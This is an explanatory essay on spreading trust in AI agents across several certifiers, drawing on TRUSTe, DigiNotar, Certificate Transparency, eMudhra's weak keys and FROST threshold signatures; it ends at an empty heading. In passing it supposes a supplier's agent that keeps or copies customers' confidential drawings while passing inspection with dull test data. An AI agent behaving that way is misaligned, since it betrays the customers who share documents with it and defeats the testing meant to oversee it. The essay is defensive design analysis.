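# Relying on Several Certifiers of AI Agents Instead of One

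## What a certifier of AI agents does, and what a second one adds

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that plans a task and carries it out with tools, for example by searching, sending messages or placing orders. A certifier of AI agents is a third party that inspects an agent, or the organisation behind it, and vouches to others for some property of it. Certifiers matter most when agents deal with unfamiliar agents that have different owners, which has begun to happen in commerce. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, wrote in the World Economic Forum's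 *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that nobody has settled how to confirm who is on the other end of such a deal.

Reid and colleagues list three grounds for trust: direct knowledge of the other side, a third party's word, and the other side's past behaviour. Strangers have no direct knowledge of each other, and an adversary can behave well until it would gain by stopping, so strangers have to rely heavily on the third party's word.

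### One purchase, two signatures

Suppose a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent needs a new supplier for a metal bracket. A supplier's agent that it has not dealt with before offers a good price, but needs the technical drawings before it can give a firm quote. The drawings are confidential, so the manufacturer wants to know whether the supplier's agent deletes a customer's documents once the quote is done. The supplier's agent responds with a certificate. (The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure, or CCTI, a research centre announced in November 2026, explains the problem with a similar example.)

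Two parties have now signed something, and they are easy to confuse. A digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps one secret and publishes the other, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact text.

Under A2A, a protocol through which agents of different organisations find and message each other, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" with its skills, its address and the login it requires. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, classes these cards as self-claims and leaves open who vouches for them. The supplier can sign the card, but signing is optional, and a signature shows at most that the supplier wrote the card. In AG2, a toolkit for building agents, the operator has to switch on signing and signature checking separately, according to the *Card Signing* documentation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats A2A's assurance as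 a baseline that holds only where agents sign their cards.

The certifier signs an attestation, which is a single statement by one certifier that a named agent has a named property. Here the property is "deletes customers' documents after use". The manufacturer is the relying party, which decides whether to deal with the agent on the strength of attestations. Its purchasing agent carries a list of the certifiers the manufacturer accepts, with their public keys, and checks each attestation. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that must hold: the statement has not been altered on its way, it comes from the certifier whose name it bears, it concerns this agent and not another whose certificate this one has borrowed, and the relying party trusts the certifier.

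Cryptography can deal with everything on that list except the last item, which is where all the trouble is.

CCTI aims to replace trusted intermediaries with cryptographic proofs drawn from a supplier's own records, which could work well for accounts or emissions. But no existing record shows how an agent behaves when someone tries to trick it, so the manufacturer still needs someone to test that.

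AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is the closest thing on the market to such a test. According to Sensiba, a firm provisionally accredited to audit against it, an auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent then faces thousands of adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make it misbehave. Fieldguide (2026), which sells agents to accounting firms, announced in May that its agents had passed, with a firm called Schellman as auditor. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, partnered with AIUC in October, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026). A certificate like Fieldguide's carries the names of both AIUC and Schellman, but a relying party should count it as a single attestation, because both firms rely on the same tests and a flaw those tests miss would get past both.

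### Four ways for a sole certifier to fail

The certifier can make an honest mistake. It makes a false acceptance when it certifies an agent that lacks the property, and a false rejection when it refuses one that has it. False acceptances are hard to avoid because no finite set of tests can show that an agent will never do something. Reid and colleagues point out that avoiding them is even harder when the other side has a reason to hide the behaviour. For example, an agent that copies only drawings that look valuable might pass an inspection that uses dull ones.

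A thief who steals the certifier's signing key can produce attestations for any agent, and these will pass every check the purchasing agent runs because the signature is genuine. Better inspection would not prevent this. Revocation, which cancels attestations already in circulation, would help, but Reid and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem for decentralised agent credentials. Without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check a credential, there is no reliable way to tell them it has been revoked. Present systems instead let credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents.

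Someone can bribe a certifier to issue one false attestation. Its customers can also capture it without any secret payment if it depends on fees from the parties it inspects and wants their repeat business. AIUC already faces this concern because it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification unlocks. In a review of the standard, Zeltser relays Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, along with the founders' defence that losses on certified agents would cost AIUC itself money. The defence has some force, but it covers only losses that lead to claims, and a manufacturer will not file a claim for leaked drawings if it never learns who leaked them.

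Finally, the certifier can go bankrupt or close the programme. If that happens, nobody renews old attestations or withdraws bad ones, and honest newcomers have nowhere to apply.

### TRUSTe

Websites tried private certification 25 years ago. TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal they could show on their registration and checkout pages. Microsoft and eBay displayed it. The seal's value to visitors depended on whether sites that had it were safer places to leave an email address.

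Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009) compared TRUSTe's member list with SiteAdvisor's data on about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software visited sites automatically, gave every web form a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed every download on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) came out as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it.

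Edelman also states that a certificate should raise a reasonable person's confidence only if trustworthy parties get it more often than untrustworthy ones do. On Edelman's counts, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the seal (874 of 516,183) and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones did (50 of 13,198), so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it a little less on seeing the seal.

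A certifier can be worse than nothing even if its inspections favor good sites, presumably because sites choose whether to apply, and those with something to hide have more to gain from a seal. Economists call this adverse selection. Responding to an early version of Edelman's study, TRUSTe (2006) objected that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Edelman can still be right if that is true, because TRUSTe was weakly screening a pool of applicants that was worse than average to begin with.

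TRUSTe also objected to using SiteAdvisor as the measure. It argued that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to err towards condemning sites, whereas TRUSTe would err towards rating companies as trustworthy. The complaint has some merit. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how much email a member could send, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests while keeping every promise TRUSTe required. But the gap persisted when Edelman controlled for popularity and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads. One certified site's form brought in 485 emails a week, which would probably bother the recipient whichever definition of trustworthy applied.

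The share of TRUSTe's members that were untrustworthy by this measure rose gradually, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (Edelman had to use each site's later behaviour as a stand-in for its behaviour at the time.) Later members benefited from the good name that respectable early members had given the seal. Meanwhile, TRUSTe did little to enforce its rules. Edelman cites two revocations in ten years and counts 3,416 complaints since January 2003, none of which led TRUSTe to demand any change from a member.

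Some of TRUSTe's mistakes were plain sloppiness. TRUSTe said a database error had put a maker of browser toolbars on its public member list, although it had never certified the company. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that some of the sites listed by mistake had been there for 17 months or longer. In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual recertification more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and admitted no wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The FTC (2015) made the settlement order final in March 2015.

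TRUSTe had a stricter rival, BBBOnLine, which examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Only 3 of the 287 BBBOnLine-certified sites in the sample, about 1%, were untrustworthy, but with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine was slow, had a backlog, and attracted few members. It closed its privacy programme to new applicants, while TRUSTe continued to operate.

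Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that certifiers of AI agents could become like TRUSTe, and suggest overseeing the certifiers and making their methods transparent. Another remedy is to rely on several certifiers instead of one.

### What happens with three

Several certifiers will sometimes disagree, so the relying party needs a rule for when to accept an agent. Under a k-of-n rule, it accepts an agent when at least k of n named certifiers attest to it. For example, suppose three certifiers each wrongly accept 10% of bad agents and wrongly refuse 5% of good ones. Suppose also, for now, that their mistakes are independent, meaning that one certifier's error makes another's neither more nor less likely.

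Under 1-of-3, a bad agent gets in unless all three certifiers catch it. Each catches it with probability 0.9, so all three do with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and the bad agent gets in the other 27.1% of the time. A good agent stays out only if all three refuse it, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or about 0.01%.

Under 3-of-3, a bad agent passes only if it fools all three certifiers, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. A good agent also needs all three to approve it, which happens with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857, so the rule rejects 14.3% of good agents.

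Under 2-of-3, a bad agent gets in if at least two certifiers err. Exactly two can err in three ways, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, for a total of 0.027. All three err with probability 0.001, which brings the total to 0.028, or 2.8%. For a good agent, the probability of being wrongly rejected is 3 × (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95) + 0.000125 = 0.00725, or 0.7%.

| Rule | Bad agents accepted | Good agents refused |
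|---|---|---|
| One certifier alone | 10% | 5% |
| 1-of-3 | 27.1% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 14.3% |

A relying party that goes from one certifier to three, and accepts an agent if any of them certifies it, nearly triples its false acceptances. Adding certifiers improves safety only if enough of them must approve. The 2-of-3 rule, which requires at least two approvals, is the only one that gives both fewer false acceptances and fewer false rejections than a single certifier.

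Sah and Stiglitz (1985) worked out the general form of this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, which compares two ways of arranging fallible people who judge projects. In a polyarchy, a second firm can accept a project that the first rejected. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from a lower bureau and then from a higher one. If each judge accepts a given project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability 2p − p² and the hierarchy with probability p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is never negative, so the polyarchy accepts more good projects and also more bad ones, however anyone defines good and bad.

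With two of the certifiers above, p is 0.1 for bad agents and 0.95 for good ones. By that formula, moving from "both must attest" to "either will do" lets in 18 more of every hundred bad agents and 9.5 more of every hundred good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many agents are bad and how much a bad one costs. If a bad deal loses as much as a good deal earns, "either will do" is the better rule once about two thirds of agents are good. If a bad deal loses ten times as much, 95% of agents have to be good.

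*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the analysis to the best size of a committee and the best level of consensus within it, which is the choice of n and k. Take the three certifiers again, and suppose 100 of 1,000 agents are bad. Requiring all three certifiers to approve an agent, instead of any two, keeps out 2.7 more bad agents but turns away about 122 more good ones. Unanimity is therefore worth requiring only if a bad deal costs more than about 45 good deals earn. That seems possible when a bad agent could leak drawings, but not when it is ordering printer paper.

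Theft and bankruptcy follow the same pattern as error. Under a 3-of-3 rule, a thief has to steal all three certifiers' keys, but if any certifier closes, no agent can be accepted any more. Under a 1-of-3 rule, one closure does little harm, but a thief needs only one key and can steal it from any of the three certifiers. A 2-of-3 rule survives one theft or one closure.

### When the certifiers share a fault

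All of this arithmetic assumes that the certifiers judge independently. Sah and Stiglitz assume the same of the judges in their model, and they explicitly leave out incentives, so the model excludes bribery. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) argues that under such assumptions, enough fallible decision makers in the right arrangement can decide perfectly, as long as their decisions are better than random and cost is no obstacle.

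Now suppose the three certifiers share a fault, or common cause, that makes them fail together. They might have bought the same test suite, read the same doctored logs, or used AI inspectors built on similar models, which researchers have found tend to err together. Suppose this fault makes all three accept 2% of bad agents, while each certifier still wrongly accepts 10% of bad agents overall, as before.

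The 2% is part of each certifier's 10%, so its other mistakes must be rarer. Call e the chance that a certifier errs on its own when the shared fault is absent, which is 98% of the time. Then:

0.02 + 0.98 × e = 0.10, so e = 0.08 / 0.98 = 0.0816.

Under 3-of-3, a bad agent gets in either through the shared fault or because all three certifiers happen to err separately:

0.02 + 0.98 × (0.0816)³ = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00054 = 0.0205.

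The unanimous rule's false acceptance rate is therefore 2.05%, about twenty times the 0.1% expected under independence, and nearly all of these false acceptances come from the shared fault. Under the 2-of-3 rule, the rate rises only from 2.8% to about 3.9%, because the stricter a rule is, the more it depends on independence. With this fault, the loss from a bad deal must be about 68 times the gain from a good one, instead of 45 times, before unanimity is worth the good agents it turns away.

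Auditing the certifiers one at a time would not reveal this problem, because each has the same 10% error rate as before. An auditor would have to compare their mistakes to find the correlated error, meaning that they are wrong about the same agents more often than independent error would produce. The correlation does not need to be large to cause this problem; between any two of these certifiers it is only about 0.18. The loss can be expressed as the effective number of certifiers, which is the number of independent certifiers that would provide as much information as the correlated ones in use. Measured by false acceptance under the unanimous rule, the effective number for these three is about 1.7.

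Adding more certifiers that share the same fault does not help, but replacing one with a different certifier does. With ten certifiers that all share the fault, and a rule that all ten must attest, false acceptance is still 2%. If the relying party instead keeps three, all of which must attest, and replaces one with a certifier that has the same 10% error rate but uses its own test and its own evidence, the shared fault affects only two of the three and false acceptance falls to 0.27%.

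A bribe paid to several certifiers at once is also a common cause of their errors, but a deliberate one. Chance might produce the shared fault 2% of the time, while a briber produces it for exactly the agent that ought to fail certification.

### Four designs and three questions

There are four main designs for spreading trust over more than one certifier. The simplest is a list of certifiers with a rule for how many must attest, which may be only one. A threshold scheme builds the required number of signers into the certificate, so no valid certificate exists until enough parties have signed. In a web of trust, any user can vouch for any other, and each user decides whom to believe. A reputation system weights each certifier's attestations by its record.

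The same three questions are useful for each of them. The first is which errors the certifiers share. The second is how much a briber would have to pay for collusion, meaning a secret agreement to give a false attestation, if the briber can approach the cheapest certifiers first. The third is who chooses the certifier. A lenient certifier loses business if the relying party chooses, but gains it if the inspected party does, because the inspected party can go certifier shopping, trying several and showing only the favourable result.

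## Website certificates: hundreds of certifiers, any one of which is enough

The web has run on a 1-of-n rule for about thirty years. When a browser opens a bank's website, it has to check whether it has reached the bank or an impostor on the route between them. It relies on certificate authorities, certifiers that vouch only that a certain public key belongs to whoever controls a certain web address. They don't vouch for the owner's honesty, so a fraudster who owns an address can get a valid certificate for it.

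### How a browser checks a site

A site's owner creates a pair of keys and sends the public one to an authority. The authority checks that the applicant controls the address, often by asking them to post a random code on the site, and then signs a certificate that links the address to the key. When a visitor arrives, the site sends the certificate and proves that it holds the matching secret key.

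The browser can check the authority's signature only if it already has the authority's public key, so browser makers ship a list of these keys, called a root store. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets the terms for joining and staying on Chrome's list. *eMudhra のインシデントは Web にとって何を意味するのか* (Jxck, 2026) describes how authorities create their root keys at a formal ceremony, inside hardware that will sign with a key but never release it. Authorities seldom use root keys to sign website certificates directly. Instead, they sign the keys of intermediate authorities, which sign the website certificates. The browser follows the signatures from the site up to a root, and accepts the site if that root is on its list.

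By default, any authority on a browser's trusted list can sign for any website address. Authorities and their intermediates hold hundreds of keys, and one bad signature from any of those keys is enough for a browser to accept a fake site. If each of 100 authorities had an independent 1% chance of a break-in each year, the chance of at least one break-in would be 63%. An attacker can ignore the well-run authorities and look for the one that is easiest to break into or bribe.

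The rule also does little to reward careful authorities. A site's owner chooses the authority but has little reason to pay for a strict one, because browsers treat all accepted authorities alike. Even if Google buys its certificate from the most careful authority, it is still exposed if a careless one signs a certificate for google.com.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries, and by 2011 it also issued certificates for Dutch government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security company Fox-IT's report on DigiNotar's collapse, traced the first intrusion to 17 June 2011, when someone got into the company's public web servers. From there the intruder moved into the office network and, on 1 July, reached the segment that held the certificate servers. That segment had no direct connection to the internet, so the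 intruder tunnelled through machines they already controlled and operated the certificate servers by remote desktop. The intruder began trying to forge certificates on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July.

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in secure hardware, but the intruder didn't need to remove them to use them. Once an employee had activated a key with a smartcard, the hardware would sign with it. DigiNotar could not produce records of when most of its keys had been active.

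DigiNotar noticed the forged certificates on 19 July, 32 days after the first intrusion, and only because staff had repaired an automatic test that had stopped working. The test compared the certificates on the servers with the office's records and found some that nobody had ordered. The company revoked the forgeries it could find, hired a security firm, and by the end of July believed it had contained the problem.

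DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered every subdomain of google.com. In August somebody used it against people in Iran. The attacker most likely planted false entries in the servers that translate web addresses into network addresses, so that a user who tried to open Gmail reached the attacker's machine instead. That machine presented the certificate, and most browsers accepted it because DigiNotar's signature was genuine. Many browsers also checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid. Fox-IT used these checks to estimate the number of victims and found 298,140 network addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The count is rough because several people can share an address and some older browsers never made the check.

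On 28 August, 49 days after the first forgery, a Gmail user posted on a Google support forum that Chrome would not open the site. Chrome had an extra check for Google's own addresses, for which it accepted only particular certificates. The attack was therefore discovered in the one place where a browser had stopped treating any single certifier's approval as enough.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 forged certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. The intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers, which also stored their own logs, and had tampered with the records. A log without suspicious entries therefore did not show that a server's certificates were genuine, and nobody could rely on any of them. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most of the browser makers that still trusted the company did the same. A court declared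 it bankrupt on 20 September.

The intruder had also left a signature that investigators recognized from a break-in that March at Comodo, another authority. It looks as if somebody was trying one authority after another to find one they could break into.

### Public logs of every certificate

Google, the victim of the forgery, had no way to learn that the certificate existed. Certificate Transparency, a design that Google engineers published in 2013, addresses this with logs that anyone can read and that operators may only add to. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft of it to several logs. Each log returns a receipt, a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed time, usually a day. The authority then includes the receipts in the finished certificate.

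Chrome, Firefox and Safari now reject public certificates that come without log receipts, and Chrome requires receipts from logs run by at least two separate operators. A forged certificate therefore has to be logged before these browsers will accept it, and the owner of the impersonated site can see it in the logs. As Jxck explains, Google searches the logs for certificates in its own name and can have a false one revoked.

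This works only if the log's operator can't delete an entry unnoticed. Each log is a Merkle tree, built with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. In practice, nobody can find two texts with the same fingerprint. In a log with four certificates, A, B, C and D, the operator hashes each certificate, then hashes A's and B's fingerprints together and C's and D's together. The operator then hashes those two results into a single top hash, and signs and publishes it. Changing any certificate would change the top hash.

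An *inclusion proof* shows that a certificate is in the log. To prove that C is in the log, the operator provides D's fingerprint and the joint fingerprint of A and B. The checker hashes C, combines that hash with D's fingerprint and then with the joint fingerprint of A and B, and checks that the result matches the published top hash. The checker doesn't need the rest of the log. For a log of a billion certificates, a proof takes about 30 fingerprints, or just under a kilobyte.

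A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the operator adds E and F. The new top hash combines the old top hash with the joint fingerprint of E and F. Anyone who kept the old top hash can ask for that fingerprint, combine the two and check whether the result matches the new top hash. If the operator has altered or removed A, it won't match.

An operator could still cheat in two ways. It might show the public one tree and a chosen victim another, each internally consistent, and watchers would catch this only by comparing the top hashes they have received. It might also issue a receipt and never add the entry, because a browser normally checks the receipt's signature and leaves checking the tree to others. Receipts therefore have to come from separate operators, who would have to collude to cheat.

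A receipt shows that a certificate is public but not that it is correct, because a log will accept a forgery if a recognised authority has signed it. If logs had existed in 2011, Google could probably have spotted the forgery within a day or two of its creation, leaving the attackers days instead of weeks to use it. A small charity that never checked the logs would have gained nothing unless somebody else checked them on its behalf.

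### A secret key that was the number 4

The logs faced a serious test in October 2026, when a researcher reported that anyone could work out the secret keys of eight intermediate authorities belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, explains the flaw. The secret key in this system should be a random number 384 bits long. The public key is a fixed point on a curve, added to itself the number of times given by the secret key. Working backwards from the public key is hopeless if the secret number is enormous, but eMudhra's were all below 256, and one was 4. Helme recovered all eight from the public certificates in under a second by trying 1, then 2, then 3, and so on.

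With any one of these keys, an attacker could have impersonated any website, just as with DigiNotar. Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, reports eMudhra's explanation that one step of its key ceremony in April 2025 was flawed, and that the flaw went unnoticed for 18 months and through two independent audits. Sectigo, a much larger authority, had also signed all eight keys in May 2025. Both authorities and both audits missed an error that a laptop can find at once. Helme points out that the certificates look normal and pass every check of their structure, so the only way to find the fault is to try guessing the key. Sectigo's signature added no safety and gave an attacker a second way to get forged certificates accepted, through Sectigo's root.

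The logs couldn't prevent any of this, but they did settle a question that Fox-IT couldn't answer in 2011. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a public notice about the incident, records that no certificates from these eight intermediates had appeared in the logs. Browsers that demand receipts would have rejected an unlogged forgery, so nobody could have used the keys against those browsers. The lack of entries was good evidence because other organisations kept the logs, whereas at DigiNotar it meant nothing because the intruder controlled them.

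Other software had no such protection. According to Helme, most programs that make secure connections without a browser, such as curl, Python and Git, don't require receipts and by default don't check for revocation either. They trust whatever list of authorities is stored on the computer. An attacker could have used a forged certificate to attack an automatic software update, and nobody knows whether this happened.

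### Checking from several places

An authority can also make a false acceptance even when its keys are safe and its staff are honest. An attacker can divert internet traffic near the authority, so that when the authority looks for its random code on the bank's website, it reaches the attacker's machine instead. The authority finds the code there and issues the attacker a certificate for the bank.

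Multi-perspective checking repeats the test from other places on the internet, so an attacker has to divert traffic on many routes at once. The CA/Browser Forum (2024), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, held a ballot on requiring this. The requirement covers checks of who controls the domain and of the CAA record, where a site's owner can list the authorities allowed to issue its certificates.

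The remote checks are being phased in. According to *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration (MPIC) Arrives*, by SSL.com, an authority, enforcement was partial from 15 March 2025, and from 15 September 2025 authorities across the industry had to refuse a certificate when the remote checks failed to back up the first one. SwissSign, a Swiss authority, gives the starting minimum as two remote locations at least 500 kilometres apart. The minimum rose to three in March 2026 and four in June, and it becomes five on 15 December. One remote location may disagree if there are up to five, and two may if there are six or more. In early December 2026, an authority that uses the minimum therefore needs its own check and at least three of the four remote checks to succeed. The remote locations that agree must also span at least two of the world regions defined by the internet's address registries.

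Checking from several locations is a k-of-n rule within a single certifier. It guards against one common cause of failure, the network path. If an attacker diverted the traffic outside a data centre, five checks from that data centre would all fail. But an attacker who has taken over the site itself will show the right code to every location. A compromised authority can also skip the checks and ignore the CAA record, so these measures would not have stopped the DigiNotar forgeries.

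### Expelling an authority

If an authority's customers don't ask it to be careful, its reason to be careful comes from browser makers, who can drop the authority from their lists. None of these repairs provides such a reason. Google's policy requires an authority's value to Chrome's users to exceed the risk of keeping it on the list.

Browser makers have stopped trusting certificates from large firms. In 2017 Google's engineers concluded that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had let other companies issue certificates in its name without proper supervision. Symantec sold the business to DigiCert, and by late 2018 Chrome had stopped accepting certificates from the old roots. In November 2024 Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust after a series of rule violations and slow corrections, and Entrust also sold its public certificate business. Neither decision followed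 a known attack on users.

In May 2025 Google announced it would stop trusting Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary by default. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* states that it expects certificate authorities to respond to incidents with demonstrable improvement. The cut-off applied only to certificates issued after 31 July 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates*.

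eMudhra's expulsion went faster. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) puts the researcher's report at 18:05 UTC on 17 October. Chrome blocked the eight keys that evening, whichever authority had signed them, and Firefox followed within hours. Apple blocked them on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th. On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the business, which by its chairman's account brought in 1% of its revenue. Chrome also set an end date for eMudhra's other root, which had no known weak keys. In Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, the stated reason is that eMudhra had not given convincing answers about how it handled its keys. The company later revoked eight more intermediates because it could not document that it had handled their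 keys safely, as Krčmář, in *eMudhra zneplatnila dalších osm mezilehlých certifikátů*, reports.

Chrome enforces that end date by checking the earliest log receipt in each certificate and rejecting the certificate if that receipt is dated after 16 November 2026. An expelled authority can't get around this by backdating its certificates, because the receipts come from logs run by others. Honest websites can keep their existing certificates while they move to another authority. The Dutch state didn't have that option in 2011 and had to replace its DigiNotar certificates under pressure, though the tax administration kept some in use with extra precautions.

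### Who watches the browser makers?

This leaves Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft with a lot of power. A site that wants to reach every visitor needs a certificate from an authority that all four accept, so any one of them can more or less end an authority's web business by rejecting it. Google reserves the right to decide at its "sole discretion", and it also runs its own authority and some of the logs.

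Browser makers' power extends well beyond punishing misconduct. Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* reports that one revision of Chrome's policy led authorities to stop issuing a class of certificate that some organisations used to identify the client in a connection. Chrome removed three DigiCert roots on 1 July 2026 because it wants roots that serve only websites, according to DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal*. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* that from March 2027 Chrome will show warnings on sites that depend on certain authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys. Governments also have a stake in this. eMudhra was one of very few Indian authorities that the major browsers accepted, and Greig quotes India's IT ministry accusing social media accounts of "fear mongering" about the incident.

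The web does now depend heavily on a few companies, as the objection says, but that is better than depending on the weakest of a hundred authorities. Users already had to trust their browser maker, which could deceive them without a false certificate because it writes the program that tells them a site is safe. When a browser maker is too strict, the false rejection is public, unlike DigiNotar's secret false acceptances, and usually comes with months of notice. It is also partly reversible, because an organisation can tell Chrome to keep trusting an expelled root on its own computers. Browser makers also don't depend on authorities' fees, and their interests are much closer to those of the relying party than to those of the sites that choose an authority.

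A list that nobody maintains is a worse danger. Brian Fox of the security firm Sonatype told Greig that dozens of products carry their own copies of the list, that each may need a separate update, and that most organisations don't know where the copies are. A program that never updates its list and ignores revocation could go on accepting the weak eMudhra intermediates until 2040, when they were due to expire.

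### Logs and expulsion for agents

The manufacturer's purchasing agent could apply the browsers' rule and refuse any attestation that lacks receipts from two separate logs. This would protect fairly well against stolen keys. A thief who signed attestations in a certifier's name would have to publish them, and the certifier could spot the forgeries by comparing the log with its own records. DigiNotar's repaired test made a similar comparison, but here an intruder couldn't edit the log.

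A log would do less about bribery and honest mistakes. Google hunts for false certificates in its own name because they hurt Google. A supplier whose agent keeps customers' drawings benefits from a false attestation that the agent deletes them, so it won't report the certifier. Somebody else has to watch, perhaps an insurer, a rival supplier or a competing certifier. After an agent was caught misbehaving, the log would at least let them look up who had vouched for it. If certifiers had to log every application when it arrived, not only the successful ones, the log would also expose certifier shopping.

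Somebody has to expel bad certifiers. Each manufacturer could keep its own list of certifiers, but most would presumably use the default that came with their software, so whoever maintained that default would have the browser makers' power. The maintainer should be somebody who loses when a bad agent gets through and who takes no money from certifiers, and the software has to fetch updates to the list. Accepting only attestations whose log receipts predate a cut-off date would also work for a certifier that had only recently become careless, but not for one whose tests had never worked, because its old attestations would be as bad as its new ones.

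Anyone who expels a certifier also needs evidence, which is harder to get for agents than for websites. An outsider could prove from the certificates alone that eMudhra's keys were worthless. An attestation that an agent deletes documents contains nothing that an outsider can recompute, so a useful log would also have to hold the test results, or at least a fingerprint of them. If challenged, the certifier would then have to produce results that match the fingerprint.

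## Threshold schemes: no certificate until several parties sign

Logs and expulsion deal with a false certificate after somebody has issued it. A threshold scheme aims to prevent false certificates by requiring at least k of n certifiers to sign before a certificate is valid. A thief who steals one certifier's key, or a supplier that bribes one certifier, then can't produce a valid certificate with that one signature.

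The simpler of the two ways to build a threshold scheme is to collect separate signatures. The supplier's agent sends several attestations to the manufacturer's purchasing agent, which checks each against the public keys on its list and counts how many different certifiers have signed. The manufacturer sets its own threshold, perhaps one certifier for printer paper and three for confidential drawings. It can see who signed and drop a certifier it no longer trusts.

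In a threshold signature scheme, each certifier holds a share of one secret key, and any k of them can together produce a single signature, which the manufacturer checks against a single public key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591; Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one such scheme. Some versions of FROST produce signatures that existing software accepts as ordinary ones.

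### One key in three pieces

FROST splits the key with Shamir's secret sharing, a method from 1979. For a 2-of-3 rule, the method works because two points determine a line.

Suppose the secret key is 7. A dealer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x, so the key is the line's height at x = 0. The arithmetic wraps around at 13, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. Certifier A receives the height at x = 1, which is 11. B receives the height at x = 2, which is 15 and wraps to 2. C receives the height at x = 3, which is 19 and wraps to 6.

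A and B can find it by extending the line back to x = 0, which gives 2 × 11 − 1 × 2 = 20, and 20 wraps to 7. A alone learns nothing, because a line through A's one point could have any height at x = 0. For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and higher thresholds use curves of higher degree.

If A and B rebuilt the key whenever they wanted to sign, the computer that did it could keep a copy and sign alone from then on. FROST lets them sign without rebuilding the key. It builds on the Schnorr signature, in which a single signer with key s picks a fresh random number r and publishes a disguised version of it. The signer hashes that version with the public key and the message to get a number c, the challenge, and then publishes z = r + c × s. A checker knows neither r nor s, but can test the equation on their disguised versions.

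With two signers it goes like this:

1. A picks the random number 5 and B picks 9. Each publishes a disguised version.
2. Both see the attestation and each other's published values, and compute the same challenge, say 3.
3. A multiplies the challenge by its share and by the 2 from the formula above, and adds its random number: 5 + 3 × 2 × 11 = 71, which wraps to 6.
4. B does the same with its −1: 9 + 3 × (−1) × 2 = 3.
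5. Anyone can add the two results to get the signature, 6 + 3 = 9.

A single signer with the whole key would have got the same answer. The random numbers add up to 14, which wraps to 1, and 1 + 3 × 7 = 22, which wraps to 9. In real schemes, keys have about 76 digits. Each signer also uses two random numbers instead of one, which blocks a forgery attack that worked on earlier schemes.

A dealer who creates the shares and secretly keeps the key can sign alone forever, so the certifiers should generate the shares jointly, which is possible but more complicated. FROST also produces no signature if one of the chosen signers sends a wrong value or stops answering. The coordinator then has to identify that signer and start again without it. Connolly and colleagues don't aim for security against quantum computers.

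For agents, the bigger drawback is that a FROST signature doesn't show the manufacturer which certifiers took part or whether the group's rule was 2-of-3 or 3-of-3. The manufacturer has to trust what the group says about its threshold, and after a false attestation it can't tell from the certificate which certifiers to drop. With only a handful of certifiers, separate signatures look like the better choice, since the extra space they take is trivial.

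### How many certifiers?

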